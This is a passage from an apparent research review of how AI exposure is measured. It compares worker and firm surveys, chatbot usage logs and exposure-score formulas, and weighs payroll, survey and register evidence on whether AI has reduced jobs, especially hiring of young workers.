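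The 14% is far below the R² of about 0.5 that Bick and colleagues found for the zeta and Felten scores. Differences between the surveys may explain part of the gap. The German survey's definition of AI covers any program or machine that independently performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, according to a separate analysis, *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026). Respondents could therefore count diagnostic software and collaborative robots. In the second half of 2024, 64% of employees reported using AI at least occasionally, about twice the rate for generative AI in the RPS at the time. Scores designed for language models are unlikely to predict robot use well.

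### What workers' answers leave out

A survey's wording and unit of analysis both change the reported rate of AI use. Only about 20% of the German employees used AI often or always. In the United States, half of employees told Gallup in February 2026 that they used AI at work in some form, but 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

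Surveys of firms give different results from surveys of workers. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that a November 2025 survey of senior leaders implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, while 41% of workers in the RPS used generative AI for work that month. A company with 1,000 staff, 50 of whom use AI, adds 1,000 people to the first count and 50 to the second. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) finds that adoption is higher in the United States than in Europe in surveys of workers, but lower in surveys of firms.

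Workers can report only the AI they know about. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because respondents may not count uses such as automatic writing suggestions. AI that an employer runs in the background is even harder to report. For example, a claims handler may not know that a model has sorted the day's cases. However, workers do know about uses that management has not organised. Among the German employees who use AI, only about a third said their employer had introduced their main tool.

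The figures may not be a true lower bound, because people may also overreport their use of AI. The Federal Reserve lists social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, among the possible reasons surveys disagree. Some people may claim to use AI because it seems modern, while others may hide their use because it feels like cheating.

Adoption surveys, however accurate, do not measure substitution. RPS respondents estimated their own time savings, which came to 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. For the 39.2% who had used AI for work in the survey week, that is an average of about 5.6% of their working time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. An employer might use those hours to cut staff or get more work done, or might not use them at all.

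Questions about delegation come closer to measuring substitution. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* covers tasks that AI performed partly or fully, and reports that workers used 66% of the outputs as produced or with minor revisions. This shows that AI does some of the work, but not whether the employer would otherwise have paid someone to do it, since workers also delegate tasks that nobody would have had time for.

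Henseke looked for an effect of AI on the content of jobs. Across Europe, 24% of workers said technology had removed some of their tasks, and 34% said it had created new ones. These answers covered all technology, so Henseke tested whether such changes were more common where AI use was higher. People in changing jobs might be quicker to adopt AI, so Henseke predicted each occupational group's AI use in a country from the group's exposure and from how common AI was in the rest of that country. The test found no clear effect on removed or new tasks. Only 12% of workers used AI, and most of them were interviewed in early 2024, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

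Surveys like these also cover only people who still have jobs. A translator who lost all their commissions to AI and stopped working would drop out of the sample. If translators who use AI are more likely to stay in work, these departures would raise the occupation's adoption rate. To detect the loss, researchers have to link AI use to later employment and pay, as Humlum and Vestergaard did by combining a Danish survey with administrative records.

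## Turning usage logs into exposure scores

AI companies' usage logs record some uses that surveys of workers miss, including requests that an employer's software sends to a model without any employee knowing. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published analyses of such logs. A log shows what someone asked for but usually not their occupation, so researchers have to infer the kind of work from the text. The people in the logs also differ from the workforce as a whole. Both problems affect any exposure score built from usage data.

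### From a conversation to a task

When a lawyer pastes a draft contract into an AI assistant and asks for tighter wording, what happens to the record depends on which company runs the assistant.

A conversation with Claude may enter the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic (2025) launched with an analysis of millions of anonymised conversations. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* later added enterprise use, meaning requests that companies' own software sends to Claude through its API (application programming interface). Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) covers the week of 5 to 12 February 2026. For the newest edition, the June 2026 report, Anthropic built a system that samples conversations every day.

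To protect privacy, Claude itself answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript. According to Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026), these include whether the person was using Claude for work, education or personal purposes. Anthropic's software also works down a hierarchy of O*NET tasks and assigns each conversation to one task. Each O*NET task belongs to one occupation, so choosing a task nearly always means choosing an occupation. For example, the lawyer's request might count as a lawyer's task or as an editor's.

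*Working with AI*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, uses about 200,000 US conversations with Copilot from January to September 2024. Software had first removed personal details. Half were a random sample of all conversations, and the other half came from conversations in which the user had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The paper classifies each conversation both by the activities the user wants help with and by the activities the AI performs. For example, when someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is operating office equipment, and the AI's action is training others to use equipment. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities do not overlap.

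Microsoft's method matches conversations to work activities rather than occupations. A language model compares each conversation with all 332 of O*NET's intermediate activities and can select several. The lawyer's request would count towards editing documents, and so towards every occupation that involves editing documents. The researchers chose this method because people in different occupations often ask for help that looks identical. For example, more than 30 occupations have their own programming tasks in O*NET, but a single intermediate activity covers all programming.

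OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT counts messages instead of conversations, according to Bick and colleagues, who compared the three companies' data with their own survey of workers. If the lawyer sends a request and five follow-ups, the exchange could count six times in OpenAI's data and once in Anthropic's. OpenAI's published occupational figures also cover only five broad groups, which are too coarse for scoring detailed occupations.

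### Microsoft's applicability score

The Microsoft researchers treat an activity as covered if it makes up at least 0.05% of the activity in their sample, which takes roughly 100 to 300 conversations. An occupation's score is then

score = w₁c₁s₁ + w₂c₂s₂ + … + wₙcₙsₙ

The sum includes only covered activities. For each activity, w is its weight in the occupation, taken from O*NET's relevance and importance ratings, c is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, and s is the share in which it showed it could do at least a moderate part of the activity. Language models judge both c and s. The researchers calculate one score from users' goals and another from the AI's actions, then average the two.

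A hypothetical information clerk's work consists of answering questions (weight 0.5), keeping records (0.3) and handling parcels (0.2). If c is 0.9 and s is 0.6 for answering questions, that activity adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27 to the clerk's score. If c is 0.8 and s is 0.5 for keeping records, that adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. Handling parcels adds nothing because nobody asks Copilot to do it, so the clerk's score is 0.39.

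The researchers advise using these scores only to compare occupations. They chose the 0.05% threshold because it left the fewest occupations with either none or all of their activities covered. A different threshold would greatly change the share of workers who appear to be affected but would barely change the ranking of occupations. The scores correlate at 0.73 with the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues.

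### Labelling use as automation or augmentation

Anthropic also classifies how people work with Claude. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which uses the company's data, counts directive use and feedback use as automation. In directive use, the user hands over the task. In feedback use, Claude keeps working in response to results such as error messages. The paper counts validation, learning and iteration as augmentation. The use is directive if the lawyer simply tells Claude to rewrite a clause, and iteration if the two go back and forth over the wording.

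Neither label shows whether AI has replaced paid work. Even augmentation may replace it, if a lawyer who refines contracts with Claude all day is doing work that a junior colleague used to do. Microsoft's researchers argue that people who draw this distinction often confuse what a technology can do with what businesses decide to do with it. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Those who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks over the next year, but they were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

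*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* finds similar numbers of automated and augmentative uses for the typical task, so the distinction is informative mainly for the few tasks that lean strongly one way. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found that augmentative uses were associated with higher wages and automated uses with lower ones. This may only mean that well-paid work more often involves open-ended problems, which people tend to discuss with an AI instead of handing over.

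### How observed exposure works

The best-known score built from usage logs is observed exposure, which Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculated from Claude data for August and November 2025. It combines those data with the 2023 task ratings. The score of a task is

task score = U × F × a

U is 1 if the task appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the raters put the task in class E1 or E2 (a 2023 score of at least 0.5), and 0 otherwise. The last term, a, ranges from 0.5, if people use Claude only for assistance, to 1, if all use is automated. An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's share of time.

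The invented insurance clerk from the section on task ratings had a beta score of 0.6. With some invented usage figures, the same clerk's observed exposure would be:

| Task | Time share | 2023 class | Work uses of Claude | Share automated | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters to claimants | 0.4 | E1 | 4,000 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Updating files in the insurer's own system | 0.3 | E2 | 60 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
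| Inspecting damage on site | 0.2 | E0 | 150 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Checking claims against policy records | 0.1 | E2 | 900 | 100% | 1 | 0.10 |
| **Observed exposure** | 1.0 | | | | | **0.40** |

If use for updating files rose from 60 to 100, the clerk's score would rise from 0.40 to 0.55. If use for letters rose from 4,000 to 40,000 and half of it was still automated, the score would not change. Observed exposure is therefore closer to a count of the tasks for which people use Claude than to a measure of how much they use it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* points out that it is also not the share of workers who use AI or the share of working time that AI has automated.

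In computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure averages 33%, although 94% of the work is feasible for a language model according to the 2023 ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory interpret the gap as room for AI use to grow. One of their examples is authorising drug refills. The 2023 raters put this task in E1, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen anyone use Claude for it.

Part of the gap comes from the formula. Tasks for which people use Claude only as an assistant count half towards the 33%, but the 94% includes no such discount. If people used Claude heavily for every feasible task in these occupations, but always as an assistant, observed exposure would still be only 47%. The 33% also leaves out work done with other companies' AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* notes that lawyers, for example, may use specialised legal services.

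The threshold also makes the result depend on the size of the sample. Massenkoff and McCrory's threshold of 100 uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a sample of around four million. In a sample twice as large, a task with 50 uses in the current data would probably reach 100, and coverage would rise without anyone changing how they work. Microsoft's warning against reading coverage as an absolute number therefore also applies to the 33%.

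According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, only 7.6% of tasks have a score above zero. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations with no coverage, such as cooks and bartenders, while computer programmers score 75% and data entry keyers 67%. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that each step involves judgement, including where to set the threshold and how much extra weight to give automated use. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This supports the ranking, but the 33% figure could still change considerably under different choices.

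The score also depends on the 2023 ratings, because any task that the raters put in E0 scores zero, however often people use Claude for it. Agreement between observed exposure and the 2023 ratings therefore doesn't confirm either. The rule has excluded little so far, since such tasks account for only 3% of Claude use, but it could exclude more as people use AI for work that the raters thought it couldn't do.

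Massenkoff and McCrory compared the scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of employment growth in each occupation from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while the 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. They call this "some validation" of their measure, but the support is weak because the comparison is with a forecast, and they note that past government forecasts of this kind added little to a simple extrapolation of earlier trends.

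In its January 2026 report, before Massenkoff and McCrory published their measure, Anthropic weighted coverage by Claude's success rate on each task and by the task's importance in the job. This changed the pattern of exposure across occupations. Claude's success rate also falls as tasks get longer, so counting uses alone tends to overstate Claude's reach in occupations with long and complex tasks.

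### Matching conversations to the wrong tasks

Observed exposure depends on assigning each conversation to the right task. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that have this task in O*NET. Most people who edit at work do so as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document, and O*NET lists only the larger task. A typical case is a lawyer's request to tighten a contract, which it is reasonable to classify as editing if the user's occupation is unknown.

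Other broadly worded tasks, such as gathering information from physical or electronic sources, are also assigned too many conversations. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of AI use in the three companies' data, compared with 22% in the survey by Bick and colleagues. Every correlation between the four sources is below 0.4, even those between the companies' data.

These errors move exposure from one occupation to another. If the software classifies lawyers' conversations under an editor's task, the editor's task easily reaches 100 uses, while the lawyers' own tasks may fall short and score zero. Massenkoff and McCrory divide the count among similar tasks, but this helps only if the task descriptions are alike, and those for preparing a legal document and editing one may not be similar enough.

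Even a perfect classifier would not make a task's share of conversations a measure of adoption. Bick and colleagues write the number of conversations about a task as

conversations = amount of work × adoption rate × conversations per use

Suppose 30% of workers use AI for each of two tasks. One task makes up 4% of all work and takes two conversations each time, and the other makes up 1% and takes one conversation. The first will generate eight times as many conversations as the second, even though adoption is the same.

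Bick and colleagues' survey isn't a perfect benchmark either, because a lawyer who uses AI mainly for editing may find that none of its ten listed activities fits. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from different labels for the same work. Bick and colleagues suggest sorting conversations into basic activities, such as writing, instead of detailed tasks. Writing was the most common use of AI in earlier rounds of their survey, as it was in OpenAI's data.

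### Who appears in the logs

Platform selection, the difference between the people who use a given AI product and the workforce as a whole, would distort the scores even if the software matched every conversation correctly. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure it with a ratio:

platform ratio = occupation's share of conversations / occupation's share of employment

A ratio of 1 means an occupation is as common in the logs as in the workforce. The table gives the ratios for some broad groups of occupations, based on Claude data from February 2026 and US employment in May 2024.

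| Occupation group | Share of employment (%) | Share of consumer conversations (%) | Share of enterprise conversations (%) | Consumer ratio | Enterprise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4 | 32.3 | 51.7 | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Education and library | 5.8 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8 | 9.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
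| Transportation and material moving | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Real differences in AI use explain some of this. In Bick and colleagues' December 2024 survey, 47.9% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations said they had used generative AI at work in the past month, compared with 11.9% in a group of service occupations that includes food preparation. That is a fourfold difference, while the consumer ratios in the table differ about 120-fold. The survey is older than the logs, but the remaining gap is too large for that to explain. Heavy users have many more conversations than light ones, and Claude is particularly popular for coding. Copilot's users are considerably less interested in computing tasks.

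Matching errors probably contribute too. Yin and Ogut treat the ratio as a description of who uses Claude, but the logs contain the matched task's occupation, not the user's. A teacher who asks Claude for a script to mark quizzes adds to the computing share. Yin and Ogut argue that matching errors arise within occupations and platform selection between them, but the editing example shows that matching errors can also move conversations from one occupation to another.

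The mix of conversations also changes over time. Yin and Ogut ranked occupations by their share of consumer Claude conversations and divided the ranking into quartiles. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quartile. Some of the movement followed the launch of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which brought in more programmers. Between November 2025 and February 2026, when Anthropic launched no major product, 14.5% moved.

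### How the choice of log changes employment estimates

Yin and Ogut then tested whether the choice of log affects conclusions about jobs. Using data on 13.1 million respondents to the American Community Survey from 2015 to 2024, they estimated the change in employment in exposed occupations after 2022 with a difference-in-differences design, and repeated the estimate with ten scores based on Claude or Copilot data.

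Yin and Ogut report that all ten estimates were negative. Among the eight scores they had not adjusted to match the workforce, the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Both of these estimates came from consumer Claude data, but from different editions. Employment fell by 0.12 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure with the December 2024 data, and by 0.22 points with the February 2026 data.

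The direction of the estimates also changed with the channel. When Yin and Ogut put consumer conversations into a formula based on observed exposure, the estimates were between −0.08 and −0.10 points. With enterprise conversations, they were between +0.02 and +0.06, but none of these enterprise estimates was statistically significant, so they are compatible with no effect or a small negative one. Using plain shares of enterprise conversations as the score gave clearly negative estimates, at about −0.15. The samples also differed in size because each source covers different occupations. The results are good evidence that estimates depend on the source, but weaker evidence that enterprise use goes with job growth and consumer use with job losses.

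To correct for platform selection, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by its platform ratio, which they call reweighting to the workforce. This shrank the estimated effect of observed exposure on employment by 93%, from −0.139 points to −0.010. The estimated effect of Microsoft's score shrank by 42%, from −0.191 to −0.110. Yin and Ogut expected a smaller correction for Microsoft's score because Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely than Claude's do.

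They also repeated the comparison with official job projections. Before reweighting, an occupation with observed exposure one standard deviation higher had projected growth 0.70 percentage points lower over the decade. After reweighting, the difference was 0.38 points. Results varied even more with other measures of AI use. Projected growth was 1.50 points lower with Microsoft's score, 1.67 points higher with workers' own reports of using AI, and 1.74 points higher with ChatGPT data. The ChatGPT figure mostly compares broad groups because the published data are so coarse. Occupations whose workers use AI most are often professional ones that may be growing for other reasons, so the link between observed exposure and weaker projected growth may depend on how the score is built.

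### Does dividing by the platform ratio work?

Yin and Ogut's correction assumes that a score rises in proportion to an occupation's share of conversations:

log-based score = platform ratio × true exposure + errors

Observed exposure doesn't work this way, because a task needs only 100 uses to count. Suppose two occupations both have an observed exposure of 0.5. The first occupation's share of conversations is ten times its share of the workforce, and the second's is a quarter of its share of the workforce. Dividing by the platform ratio gives the first a score of 0.05 and the second a score of 2, which is impossible for a measure that cannot exceed 1. Conversations beyond the threshold didn't raise the first occupation's score, so there is no tenfold inflation to remove. When Yin and Ogut rebuilt observed exposure with newer conversation shares, one occupation scored 1.07, which shows that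 their version follows a different formula.

Platform selection affects observed exposure mainly at the threshold. If few cooks use Claude, their tasks don't reach 100 uses and get a score of zero. Reweighting can't restore these tasks, because dividing zero by any ratio still gives zero. A suitable correction would adjust the number of uses before applying the threshold, so that tasks in occupations with few Claude users would need fewer uses to count. Outside researchers can't easily do this, because the threshold also protects privacy, and scores for tasks below it would rest on very few conversations.

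For a score that consists only of conversation shares, reweighting removes everything to do with AI:

conversation share / (conversation share / employment share) = employment share

Yin and Ogut acknowledge this. A milder form of the problem affects reweighted observed exposure, which gives higher scores to occupations with many workers but few conversations. After reweighting, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations. Statistical assistants, a small occupation, fall by 340 places. Microsoft's score has a different problem. Its method never assigns conversations to occupations, so its published formula contains no conversation share to divide out.

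The smaller estimates after reweighting don't show that the correction removed a bias, either. Yin and Ogut standardise every score before estimating its effect. In their model, this means that

estimated effect = true effect × correlation between the score and true exposure

A correlation cannot be greater than 1, so an imperfect score can only make the effect look smaller. If reweighting had brought observed exposure closer to true exposure, the estimated effect should have grown, but it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 points. One possible reason is that the reweighted score is a worse measure of exposure. Another is that the model is wrong and something other than AI, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology, affects both employment and the occupations that use Claude.

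The second explanation has some support, because with six of the ten scores, employment in more exposed occupations was already on a different path before 2023. If that explanation is right, the original estimate may be too large, but dividing by the platform ratio does not show by how much. Yin and Ogut say the true effect lies between the two estimates, but this depends on an assumption that they acknowledge nobody can check with current data.

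Whether to divide by the platform ratio also depends on what the score is for. Yin and Ogut define true exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could take over or assist with, so differences in use between occupations distort their measure. Massenkoff and McCrory want to measure which feasible tasks people already do with AI, so some of those differences belong in their score. Dividing by the platform ratio removes real differences in adoption along with those caused by Claude's particular popularity among programmers.

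Reweighting is still a useful check. If a result disappears after reweighting, it depends heavily on which occupations use the product. Yin and Ogut's other recommendations are easier to defend. They ask researchers to repeat their analysis with data from several platforms, and to report separately what AI can do, how many workers use it and how they use it.

### Customer service representatives

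Sources can differ widely on a single occupation, such as customer service. According to The Decoder, customer service representatives have an observed exposure of 70.1%, second only to computer programmers. Massenkoff and McCrory explain that the occupation's main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. But in the survey by Bick and colleagues, these workers use AI much less than the 2023 ratings would predict. In the wider group of office and administrative occupations, 18.5% of workers reported using generative AI at work in December 2024.

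Both results can be correct, for the same reason as when an automated system answers receptionists' calls. If a phone company uses Claude to answer billing questions on its website, every answer adds to the API traffic for customer service tasks, even if the company's representatives never use AI.

Microsoft similarly distinguishes the user's goal from the AI's action. A customer who asks Copilot how to reset a router wants help with a technical problem, while Copilot does what a support agent would do. Copilot's action counts towards the support agent's occupation, although no support agent took part. Some of these customers would otherwise have phoned the company, so Copilot did work that someone would have been paid to do, while others would have searched the web or given up.

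Reweighting changes the scores again. Customer service representatives rise by 145 places in Yin and Ogut's ranking, largely because the occupation employs so many people. The rise is consistent with the idea that enterprise software is taking over their work, but the reweighting uses no evidence about enterprise software. It would also raise a large occupation whose workers had few conversations with Claude because AI was of little use to them.

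The API figures also count requests, not companies or workers, so a hundred requests about billing could come from a hundred firms or from one. They don't show whether a firm's system replaced its representatives, answered questions outside office hours or took over from an older automated phone menu. To find out, a researcher would need the company's records of how many enquiries people handled, and how many people it employed to handle them, before and after it introduced the system.

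## Which measures have tracked lost work so far

Few researchers can see a company's records of who handled which enquiries, so most look for lost work in payrolls, household surveys, tax registers and company spending. Their findings depend heavily on whose outcomes they compare. An occupation's exposure score has so far predicted almost nothing about unemployment, but it identifies fairly well the occupations where employers are hiring fewer 23-year-olds.

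### Young workers in exposed occupations

The largest measured loss is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with over 26 million workers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers give each worker the GPT-4 beta score of their occupation from the 2023 ratings and sort occupations into five groups by score.

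Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. With the same growth everywhere, the exposed occupations would have had 1.10 times as many young workers as in 2022. They had 0.89 times as many, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19, or 19%

The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a gap of 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so a researcher who ignored age would see a mild slowdown.

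Most of the loss came from firms hiring fewer young people. Separation rates, which count everyone who leaves a firm for any reason, fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. A gap in hiring rates between the two groups opened after 2022. Base pay hardly differed between them, but ADP's figures exclude bonuses, commissions and shares.

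Usage logs improve predictions of lost work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude to measure how much people use it for each occupation's tasks, and what shares of that use are automation and augmentation. In a regression with all three measures, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was 9.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. The difference was 3.6 points for people aged 26 to 30 and less than one point for those over 50. After controlling for automation, overall use had no significant association with young people's employment. Augmentation was associated with gains of about 2.4 points among workers aged 41 to 49. In later logs, which include requests from companies' own software, automation was associated with a similar reduction in growth for the youngest group, 8.4 points.

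How people use AI therefore predicted lost hiring better than how much they use it. But this compares occupations, so other differences between the work people hand over to an AI and the work they talk through with it could partly explain the result.

### How much of the gap comes from AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have estimated AI's effect. Education complicates the comparison because exposed occupations employ more graduates, and young graduates may have struggled in recent years for other reasons, such as pandemic disruption to their studies. In a sample of firms that ADP has covered since 2018, employment growth for the youngest workers was 18 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cut this gap to 9 points, which was only marginally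 significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment cut the gap from 19 points to 6, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

It isn't clear which estimate is better. If AI is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, then education is part of how AI affects jobs, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect. The adjustment is also hard to make because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few unexposed occupations to compare with graduate-heavy exposed ones. Education probably isn't the whole explanation, because exposed jobs also declined relative to unexposed ones among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, for workers up to the age of 30.

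Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office workers could work from home and others could not. It has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. The pandemic gain had already disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, which is a reason to think the later decline is something new. But exposed occupations were already losing ground before the release, and whatever caused that may have continued.

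Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Excluding computer occupations barely changed the estimate, and excluding technology firms reduced it only slightly. The estimate was still 18 points after adjusting for how strongly an occupation responds to interest rates, and 15 to 17 points after adjusting for remote work. The gap also kept widening after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

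The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's data. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. In education, health and public administration, however, young people's employment grew 25 points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed according to the survey, but 7 points less according to ADP's data. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the Census Bureau revised the survey's population weights for 2024, and it advises against comparing totals across the change. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's gap to 4.7 points,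 still far below ADP's. ADP's sample also leans towards large firms, so some of the young workers missing from its data may have gone to small ones.

The objection that popular scores mostly capture cognitive work applies here too. Across 773 occupations, Rai found that the GPT-4 score correlates at 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.83 with an index of manual ability. Felten's score correlates at 0.85 and −0.91 with the same indexes, and at 0.86 with the GPT-4 score. Occupations that score higher on either measure tend to pay more, but the association turns negative once Rai adjusts for cognitive content. Anything that hurt desk workers after 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

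Rai tested pay, not the hiring of young people, so the objection applies to hiring only by analogy. But it weakens one of the robustness checks in the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures, but three of the five are versions of Felten's score. They did not try Webb's patent-based score, which is almost uncorrelated with the other two. The automation result is harder to dismiss this way, because two kinds of desk work can differ in whether people hand tasks to Claude or work through them with it.

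### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Researchers who look at whole occupations find very little lost work. Massenkoff and McCrory, who introduced observed exposure, used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among workers in the top quarter of the score with unemployment among the 30% of workers whose occupations score zero. The gap has changed slightly since the release of ChatGPT, but the change is indistinguishable from zero. The two groups were very different to begin with. The exposed workers earn 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them have graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the other group.

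The test would detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that a similar doubling among the most exposed workers, from 3% to 6%, would be visible in their data. Their result is good evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations, but it provides little evidence about smaller losses.

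Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) tested whether findings about AI exposure and lost work depend on the exposure score used, in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation. They compared five scores: Felten's, Webb's, the human and GPT-4 versions of the 2023 ratings, and a similar set of ratings by GPT-3.5. With Felten's score, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labour force or to move to less exposed occupations.

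Unemployment rose faster among exposed workers on only two of the five scores, the two that rely on a language model's judgement. The difference was 0.2 points with the GPT-4 ratings and 0.3 points with the GPT-3.5 ratings. Both differences are tiny, and one or two small positive results are unsurprising across five scores and several outcomes.

The GPT-4 ratings are the same ones that produced the 19% gap in the payroll data. Most of the contrast between 0.2 points and 19% must therefore come from the outcome and the people compared, although the payroll figures also run more than a year later. Young people account for less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even a gap of 21 points in their employment growth amounts to at most

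0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2% of the jobs in the sample. Some of those who missed out will have found other work. Many of the rest won't appear in the unemployment figures for exposed occupations, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the last job they held, and a graduate looking for a first job hasn't had one.

To get around this, Massenkoff and McCrory measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. Each month, a stable 2% or so of them start a job in an unexposed occupation. The rate for the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT, that rate is 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Older workers show no such fall.

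The young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to college, and surveys often record job changes badly. The 14% is weak evidence on its own, but it matters more because the payroll data, which come from a different source and use a different exposure score, point the same way. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), also concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small and that AI may be part of the reason the job market is difficult for new graduates.

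### People who use AI and workplaces that encourage it

Occupation scores can't show whether the people who use AI are the ones whose work changes. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) therefore surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2024 about their own AI use. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

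Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar colleagues who didn't, by about 9% if their employer encouraged it and 4% if it didn't. Register data show that these differences already existed before ChatGPT, so researchers using a survey without earlier pay records could easily have attributed them to AI. When Humlum and Vestergaard instead compared changes since November 2022, they found no effect on earnings, hours or hourly pay, and their margin of error rules out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true for people who use chatbots daily and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. The estimates for single occupations were also close to zero, though much less precise.

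Users changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024 they were also working more hours in their newest occupation, by about 4% of a full-time job. The users who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but there were too few of them to raise average earnings.

Humlum and Vestergaard drew their sample in June 2024 from people working in the 11 occupations, so the results for workers leave out anyone who had already lost a job and left the trade. To find those people, they looked at workplaces, because the registers list each workplace's past and current staff. Staff who were there before chatbots arrived worked as many hours afterwards, counting hours in any job, whether or not their employer encouraged chatbots.

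Early-career employment has fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark, as it has in the United States. If chatbots caused this, the workplaces that encourage them should have cut back most. But their total hours changed no differently from other workplaces' hours, with effects above 2% ruled out. The share of early-career staff changed no differently either, and here the data exclude a fall of more than a third of a percentage point. Since about 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, the largest decline they could account for is

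0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The early-career share fell by about 0.6 points over the period, so these workplaces could explain at most about a quarter of it.

That result is strong evidence about chatbots that staff use but weaker evidence about AI in general, because the researchers classified workplaces by whether employees said their employer encourages chatbot use. A firm that uses a language model to answer its customer helpline may not encourage its staff to use chatbots. The researchers would then count it as not having adopted AI, and any hiring it stopped would make adopters and non-adopters look more alike.

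### Firms that adopt AI

Newer studies classify firms by what they report or buy. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *Prompting Change*, a set of conference slides by economists at Denmark's central bank, linked a survey of about 4,000 firms to employment records for 2018 to 2025. They compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never adopted it. After two years, employment at the adopters was about 8% lower than if their earlier growth had continued. Average pay did not change. The shortfall came from reduced hiring and was concentrated among people under 30 and the highly educated.

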